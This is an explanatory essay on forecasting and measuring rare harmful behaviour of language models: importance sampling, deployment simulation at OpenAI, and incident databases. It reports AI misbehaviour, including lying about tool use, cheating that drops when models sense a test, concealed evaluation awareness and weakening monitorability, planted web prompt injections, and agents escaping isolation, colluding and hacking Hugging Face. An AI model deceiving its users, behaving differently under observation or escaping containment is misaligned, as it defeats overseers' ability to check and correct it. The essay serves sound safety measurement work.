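Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began with brute-force sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to five small open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Judge errors accumulate over so many samples, so some of the answers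 counted as harmful could be false alarms.

To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The estimate is the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by the total number of answers sampled. On average, the weighting cancels the over-representation of harmful cases, as it does with Pinterest's samples.

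Suppose a query has two possible harmful answers, A and B. The original model gives A with probability 0.00009 and B with probability 0.00001, so its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version gives A 10% of the time and B 20% of the time. The weights are 0.0009 for A and 0.00005 for B. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 50 of A and 100 of B, and the estimate would be (50 × 0.0009 + 100 × 0.00005) / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

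The method works badly if the unsafe version rarely gives a harmful answer that accounts for much of the original's elicitation probability. If both versions also give a harmful answer C with probability 0.0001, the true elicitation probability doubles to 0.0002. In 95% of samples of 500, C never appears and the estimate stays near 0.0001. In most of the rest, C appears once with a weight of 1, which raises the estimate to about 0.0021, about ten times the true value. Angell and colleagues limit this problem by blending the unsafe version with the original and tuning the blend on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

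A measurement that took less compute made it practical to test how much wording matters. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated elicitation probability on Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. Direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests supported the general pattern. In 100 tries per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings. A test with one wording per request could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk from users who ask for the same thing in their own words.

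Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst elicitation probabilities among the other 70%, with good results. This is much easier than forecasting a deployment, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would put versions of almost every request in both groups. The calculation also assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one tested. Jones and colleagues' line is meant to account for such queries, and it could use better estimates of elicitation probability as inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same combination for its own estimates.

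Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of building an unsafe version, and periodically shifts effort towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in the rare event.

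*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and responses, and tests it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those a very long one, and 10% of those an extreme one, then 1 in 1,000 prompts produces an extreme answer. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model produces excessively long output. But the prompts were text the researchers generated from random numbers, and changing the generator changed the probabilities substantially. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of prevalence in deployment.

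Kim and colleagues used importance sampling to choose prompts, which reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. They could calculate the importance weights because they had written the problem templates and knew the probability of every prompt. Nobody knows these probabilities for the requests that the public will send.

### When future queries differ from the test

Anthropic compares the forecasting method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above it would not reveal it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines the equivalent problem for language models. According to the paper, a straight-line forecast works only if the trend stays straight up to the size of the deployment and the test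 includes the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100.

They tested the forecast on real users' prompts labeled toxic in WildChat. The score was based on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven open models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model (median over 200 random draws). Test and deployment prompts came from the same pool, so these errors arose without any change in what users asked.

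A test of 44 prompts is smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used, and choosing each model's worst deployment size makes the result look worse. In larger tests of one of the models, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts of a similar offensive-word score were too low on average with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An analyst therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin.

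Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from one pool, and say they did not study changes in the kinds of query. Schwarzer and Niekum studied such changes in a game where users try to extract a password from a small model. When test and deployment contained the same mix of attacks, forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically wrong by a factor of about 60. When the test contained only the mildest type of attack and the deployment contained the other types, the typical error grew to a factor of about 5,000, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

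Their remedy is to train the model to fit the forecast. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of 3.2. This training requires samples of the queries the model will face, so it doesn't help with types of attack that nobody anticipated.

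Attackers who learn from each other break the assumption in a different way. In the worked example, a million queries produce about one failure, because the worst query has a 1 in 15 chance of working and one person sends it once. If that person posts the query online and copies make up 1% of the next million queries, the model will fail about 650 times. The copies raise the attempt rate, which the forecast takes from the test set, without changing any query's elicitation probability.

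Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, then updating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment. This should work best for failures that ordinary users run into by accident, since their requests probably change more slowly than attackers' requests. A developer can check how slowly they change by making forecasts from one period's traffic and comparing them with the next period's traffic.

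## Forecasts checked against production traffic

OpenAI has compared forecasts with production traffic for four releases in its GPT-5 series. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often each new model would misbehave, then measured how often it did after release. They tested two simpler forecasts the same way. One converted scores on deliberately difficult prompts into production rates, and the other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Few safety tests are checked this way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, found none whose results had been validated against data on real incidents.

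### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
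4. Have a grader, another language model with a fixed prompt for each category, label every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

An attack success rate estimates only the success probability in the incident-rate equation. Simulation estimates the attempt rate and the success probability together, because its sample contains risky requests in the same proportions as user traffic. Its forecast is therefore already expressed as misbehaving replies per 100,000. It doesn't estimate the equation's last term, the probability that a misbehaving reply harms someone.

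The data consisted of about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The grader looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered a second set on 20 April, and looked at the outcomes the next day. They therefore made the main GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes, although the model was already in use.

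### What the difficult prompts predicted

OpenAI's system cards report scores on "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The GPT-5.5 card, for example, reports a 17.8% failure rate on harassment. The prompts are selected adversarially, although nobody attacks the new model live. OpenAI has used the scores in launch decisions. Scores were available for nine of the disallowed-content categories.

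A developer might use such scores only to tell whether a new model is better or worse. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. Williams and colleagues tested whether models with better scores misbehaved less in use. In 13 cases, a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these cases, and simulation did so in 12.

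Three of the six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0% on the difficult prompts and the researchers counted the ties as wrong. Excluding extremism, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and simulation in 9. In the other three misses, the difficult prompts pointed in the wrong direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, failures on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the difficult prompts were right in 9 and simulation in 8. There are few cases, and they aren't independent because the same nine categories recur at every release.

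Forecasting the production rate itself is harder, because no single factor converts test failure rates into production rates. GPT-5.2 failed on 3.9% of the difficult sexual-content prompts and produced disallowed sexual content in 88.7 of every 100,000 production replies, so the test rate was about 44 times the production rate. For self-harm, the model failed on 4.7% of the difficult prompts and in 5.0 of every 100,000 production replies, a ratio of about 940.

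The researchers therefore fitted a separate line for each category, using logarithms of both rates:

ln(production rate) = α × ln(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

The constant β sets the general level for the category, and the slope α determines how strongly the forecast responds to the score. With α = 1, doubling the test failure rate doubles the forecast. With α = 0.5, it raises the forecast by about 41%. Each line had only three data points, one for each of the earlier models. Entering GPT-5.4's score then gave the forecast. The figures for sexual content show how this can go wrong:

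| Model | Failures on difficult prompts | Production rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 53.9 forecast, 110.2 observed |

The line fitted to the three earlier models has a negative slope (about −0.96) because models with worse scores had lower production rates. The fit therefore converted GPT-5.4's worse score into a forecast of improvement, and the true rate was twice the forecast. Without the fit, the rise from 3.9% to 6.7% would have correctly indicated the direction of change. Simulation predicted 92.1.

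Scores of zero caused larger errors. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers applied a standard correction, adding half a failure to the count and one trial to the total. The forecast from the line was then 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. For extremism, the three earlier scores were all zero, so there was no trend to fit. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 4.6.

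In the other seven categories, the converted scores were within a factor of about 2.1 of the observed rate. Across all nine categories, simulation was off by a factor of about 3.5 at most.

To compare the two methods, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. Simulation scored better in 6 of the 9 categories, and a test on the average difference gave p = 0.0469. The test assumes that if the methods were equally good, each category's difference would have been equally likely to favour either one. Of the 512 ways to assign the nine signs, 24 give an average difference that favours simulation at least as strongly as the observed one, and 24/512 is the p-value.

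Sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism account for about 97% of simulation's net advantage. In the other six categories, the two methods performed almost equally well. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against fitting a line to three points than against using difficult prompts. Forecasts from difficult prompts might be considerably better with ten past releases and no zero scores.

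The forecasts registered before release gave a p-value of 0.13, and the blind forecasts from April gave 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found an error in their calculation of the difficult-prompt forecasts. Correcting it made those forecasts stronger and raised the p-value to 0.0469. They say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

### Against the assumption that nothing changes

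The cheapest forecast for a new model is the old model's production rate. Simulation scored better than this in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few categories decided the result, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
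| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The strongest evidence for the method is that simulation almost exactly forecast the rise in lying about tools, which more than tripled. But simulation also forecast that invented facts would fall by half, and they rose. It did worse on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Simulation forecast that this minor problem would almost disappear, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

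OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and observed rates on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, and a median error of a factor of 1.5. These statistics don't settle whether simulation improves on simpler forecasts. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives a correlation of about 0.87 and a median error of about a factor of 1.5, almost identical to simulation's figures for the same categories.

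OpenAI argues that the categories with large changes matter most. Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. OpenAI's argument fairly describes what the method is for, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. Selecting categories because their rates changed also guarantees that a no-change forecast looks bad.

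Before release, a developer can see where the simulation predicts a large change. For GPT-5.4, it predicted one in six categories, with a rate either at least about double GPT-5.2's observed rate or at most about half of it. The rate then moved in the predicted direction in four of the six. In the other two, calculator hacking and invented facts, the simulation predicted a fall that didn't happen. On this evidence, developers have good reason to investigate a predicted jump before release, but they can't yet rely on a predicted fall.

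### An unfaithful environment or changed traffic

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model send different messages. The researchers separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, where the messages are right by construction. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / observed = (rate on own traffic / observed) × (forecast / rate on own traffic)

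The first ratio measures the error from the environment, and the second measures the error from changed traffic. These errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate and the old traffic raises it by half, the forecast is 75% of the true rate, which is closer than it would be with either error alone.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software used in production. They say they have since fixed this.

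That is encouraging, because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will do. But the traffic had little time to change, since the GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 conversations began on 12 March. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Rates also typically varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during those deployments. The researchers now think that sampling only the most recent traffic would have been better.

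Agents make the environment much harder to reproduce. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. The simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services.

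The study tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A separate model was given pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories, but the study doesn't report whether it was. For agents, the evidence therefore shows that the simulation looks realistic, which is a weaker result than a confirmed forecast.

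### Models that recognise a test

Test results also might not carry over to real use because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions. The monitors also searched for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded. The scheming tests in the table check whether a model secretly pursues its own aims.

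| Share of transcripts | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The model also classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary coding, mathematics and question-answering tests as tests. It mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

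These results support using simulation to keep models from recognizing a test, but they don't explain why difficult prompts produced poor forecasts. Those prompts also came from real users, so they should look much less like a test than a constructed scenario does. The way OpenAI selected them is the likelier explanation.

Measures based on a model's written reasoning can miss a lot. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports, based on tests of unreleased models, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. *Evidence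 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

A model that notices it is being tested may behave no differently, or it may behave better or worse than it would in use. The usual worry is that it behaves better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The work covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

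OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its own agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in production, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in production. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the test's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the rate. The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's added line both announced a test and hinted at what the test measured.

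An analyst therefore can't correct a test result for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin, and developers don't always publish the information needed for a better correction. Anthropic reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it saw the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

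### Public conversations as a substitute

Only a developer can replay its own private traffic. To test what an outsider could do, the researchers replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, dating from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

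Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the check to five OpenAI models and found a wider spread. They report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Six categories tied to tool use and longer tasks, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. Such ratios can become very large when one of the rates is near zero, so the 37 should not be used as a correction factor. The weaker forecasts in these categories are unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

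Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The error rose much more for one category, concealing uncertainty, where the grader has to judge what the model privately thought.

Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating alignment tests, and for these the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This close agreement is odd because WildChat consists of ordinary chat, while Petri is designed to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that extends to serious cases,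 or that common faults may drive Petri's scores too. Neither ranking has been compared with the other developers' production rates, which would require data from those developers.

Some published studies from outside OpenAI, such as Zhang's on coding agents, measure real use, but a rate measured after the fact doesn't test a forecast. In a less formal check, OpenAI built adversarial tests from the failures of an internal model that had misbehaved on long tasks, and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This supports using adversarial tests to guide repairs, at least when the tests come from real failures, but it doesn't show that a test score can be converted into an incident rate.

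### What the forecasts leave out

The main comparison covers consumer ChatGPT. It excludes business accounts, software that calls the models directly, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. A company that builds a customer-service agent on the same model can't assume its rates will be similar.

The forecast and measured rates also both count replies that a grader flagged, rather than actual harm. Both rely on the same grader, so its mistakes tend to appear in both and make them agree. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add about 10 per 100,000 to each rate, which is more than the measured rate for self-harm.

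The sampled conversations contain the tricks that people tried on the old model. The new model writes only one reply to each, so an attacker can't respond to a refusal by trying something else. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments, but those experiments concerned the overall rates. The study has no separate forecast for determined attackers. They are presumably a small share of ChatGPT's users, so their success rate could double without much effect on the overall rates.

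The simulations also can't reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages would see 5,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

Unlisted kinds of misbehaviour must be even more common for the audit to catch them reliably. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers infer that any such kind occurred in at most about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and they assume that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is one case, in which a retrospective audit of simulated conversations would have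 caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling. This could extend the method to rarer failures that old conversations can trigger. It wouldn't help with failures that depend on something only the new model can do, because nobody had a reason to ask the old model for it.

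## What incident records show about real frequency

Unlike deployment simulation, which starts from a model's replies, incident records start from events that somebody noticed, considered harmful and wrote down. An analyst can't use the public collections on their own to check an incident rate estimated from test results, because they don't show how much use produced the recorded incidents or what share of all incidents they contain.

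### What the collections count

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly from the news, and on editors to turn them into entries. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months.

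Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading such totals as frequencies. After reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched older local press coverage, which is why at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Another entry concerns an arrest in Maryland in 2021. The rise from 109 to 148 therefore partly reflects what the editor searched for over the summer.

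The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and almost entirely automated collection. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. The page gives two different figures for new entries, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 435 entries in one month at the start of 2026 and a recent monthly average above 300, so the monitor gains about as many entries in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year.

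Some collections are much narrower. METR's is limited to agents built by the major AI companies, and its cases include escapes from test environments, fabricated results and actions that the user didn't want. It had 44 cases when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

All these totals depend on which incidents become public. A faked video of a politician is made to be seen, but a company has good reason not to disclose that its agent has corrupted its accounts.

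### Twice the reports, half the rate

In this invented example, public reports double from one year to the next:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if use became safer | Year 2, if use became more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Incidents per million sessions | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Incidents | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Share reported | 5% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 200 |

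The database looks the same in both versions of the second year, even though the incident rate halves in one and doubles in the other. Knowing the number of sessions would not be enough to tell them apart, because the share of incidents reported also differs.

The OECD divides its incident counts by the number of AI-related events in the news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation of the monitor's data, finds that incidents have risen in number but stayed stable relative to all AI-related events. The OECD website says they have fallen as a share of AI news. In both cases, the denominator measures press interest in AI. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, the proportion of incidents would fall even if AI were no safer.

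### An index of incidents per use

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They don't claim to estimate an absolute rate. Their question is whether incidents or use grew faster between 2023 and 2025, and they answer it with two composite indices:

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
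| OpenAI's content notices, moderation actions and child-safety reports | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's banned accounts and child-safety reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving generative AI | Tokens (pieces of text or other data) that models process |
| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

The incident and usage indices are averages of data series, each divided by its 2023 value. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of the two is 0.196, so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025.

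To test this, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out one series at a time. It ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. With two series left out, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own disclosures remained, and most of those have no 2023 figures.

The published numbers don't quite fit the method. Removing one of four positive numbers can raise their average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to no more than 5.03. But removing the AI Incident Database raises it to 5.94. Series that lack a 2023 value probably enter the average in some other way not explained in the appendix.

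A more serious limitation is that leaving out series can't reveal a bias that most of them share. If the chance of an incident entering the record had dropped from 10% to 2%, the ratio would have fallen by 80% with no change in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect a similar bias in the AI Incident Database. They expect growing public attention to inflate its incident counts and growing familiarity with AI to deflate them, and they think the second effect is much stronger.

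The company figures depend on how hard each company looks for violations, and they mix harms with misuse that the company stopped in time. Trout and colleagues argue that counting prevented harms makes their result conservative, because it inflates the incident index. That holds only if the inflation grew over the period, because an overcount by the same factor every year cancels out when each series is divided by its first value. Single decisions can also dominate the data. One automated clean-up of shared ChatGPT links would have made up over 80% of OpenAI's own-initiative moderation actions in 2024, so Trout and colleagues excluded it.

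Only one of the comparisons in the appendix uses incident and usage data from the same provider. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation series grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. The steepest decline comes from dividing public incidents, which roughly doubled, by business spending on models, which grew 25-fold, even though most of the recorded incidents involve consumers. The appendix provides good evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but little evidence that the risk per use fell by anything like 80%.

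### How often anyone attacks

Incident records omit most failed attacks, much as terrorism data omit foiled plots, so evidence on the attempt rate has to come from elsewhere. Developers see attempts on their own services and publish some totals. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

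The last figure is more than 16 times the one from a year earlier, but Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts, so the ban rate can't be calculated. Anthropic has also widened its stated grounds for a ban beyond breaches of the usage policy to include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. It reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, compared with 3% a year earlier, which may mean that it now bans more innocent users. The number of banned accounts also differs from the number of attempts, because one person can open fifty accounts or make fifty attempts from one account.

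Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel operations, not typical misuse. The cases show what capable attackers try, but they can't be used to estimate how many attackers there are. A single case can also involve many victims. In one, criminals who broke into a software provider took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

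Hostile instructions planted in web pages are easier to count, because anyone can search the public web. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and checked the matches partly by hand. They found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million, and on 285 of 24.8 million websites, or about 11 per million. Both figures are minimums, because the search misses instructions that don't use the known phrases.

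Few of the instructions were dangerous. Two further sources brought the collection to 15,387 instances, more than half of which told the model to produce rubbish, such as a string of random numbers. Many others came from site owners trying to protect their content or unmask bots. Only 13 instances were attempts to extract data, and 157 were attempts to make an agent run a command, such as one that deletes files. These two kinds appeared on at most 151 pages. Even if all 151 had been in the main search, they would have made up one in eight million of its pages.

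An incident rate depends on how often agents encounter planted instructions, not on how many pages contain them. If an agent opened 20 random web pages per session, it would encounter a planted instruction in about 160 of every million sessions. When Khodayari and Acharya had 13 models summarise pages with such instructions, compliance ranged from 0.2% to 1.1% for formats that preserved the page's structure and reached 8% for smaller models reading plain text. At those rates, the agent would obey in roughly 0.3 to 13 of every million sessions, usually by producing nonsense. But agents don't open pages at random, and a serious attacker would choose pages that agents visit often, so one planted review on a busy shopping site could reach more agents than instructions on a thousand rarely visited blogs.

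Google ran a similar search on monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the number of instructions it found, so the increase doesn't show how common they are. Both searches cover only the public web, but attackers also hide instructions in documents and emails. For example, the AI Incident Database lists a petition to a Brazilian labour court with a hidden prompt apparently aimed at the court's AI system. None of these sources measures how common such documents or emails are.

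Production monitoring has the best denominator, but OpenAI's rates per 100,000 ChatGPT replies leave out attacks that the model resisted. A developer could also run a separate grader over users' messages and publish the number of attempted attacks per 100,000.

### One break-in or seven hundred

Even with a perfect measure of use, an incident rate depends on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much this can matter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared channel and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

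The AI Incident Database records all of this as one incident, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. The OECD monitor has at least six entries for it. The first, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is from 21 July. Others followed on 25 July, 26 July and 6 August. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), from 28 July, added a second victim. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), from 6 September, combines the attack with a different episode.

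The OECD's method makes such duplicates likely. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably become a separate event. A language model is supposed to merge similar entries, but it evidently didn't merge these. An incident that stays in the news for weeks can therefore count several times, while an equally harmful one that the press drops after a day counts once.

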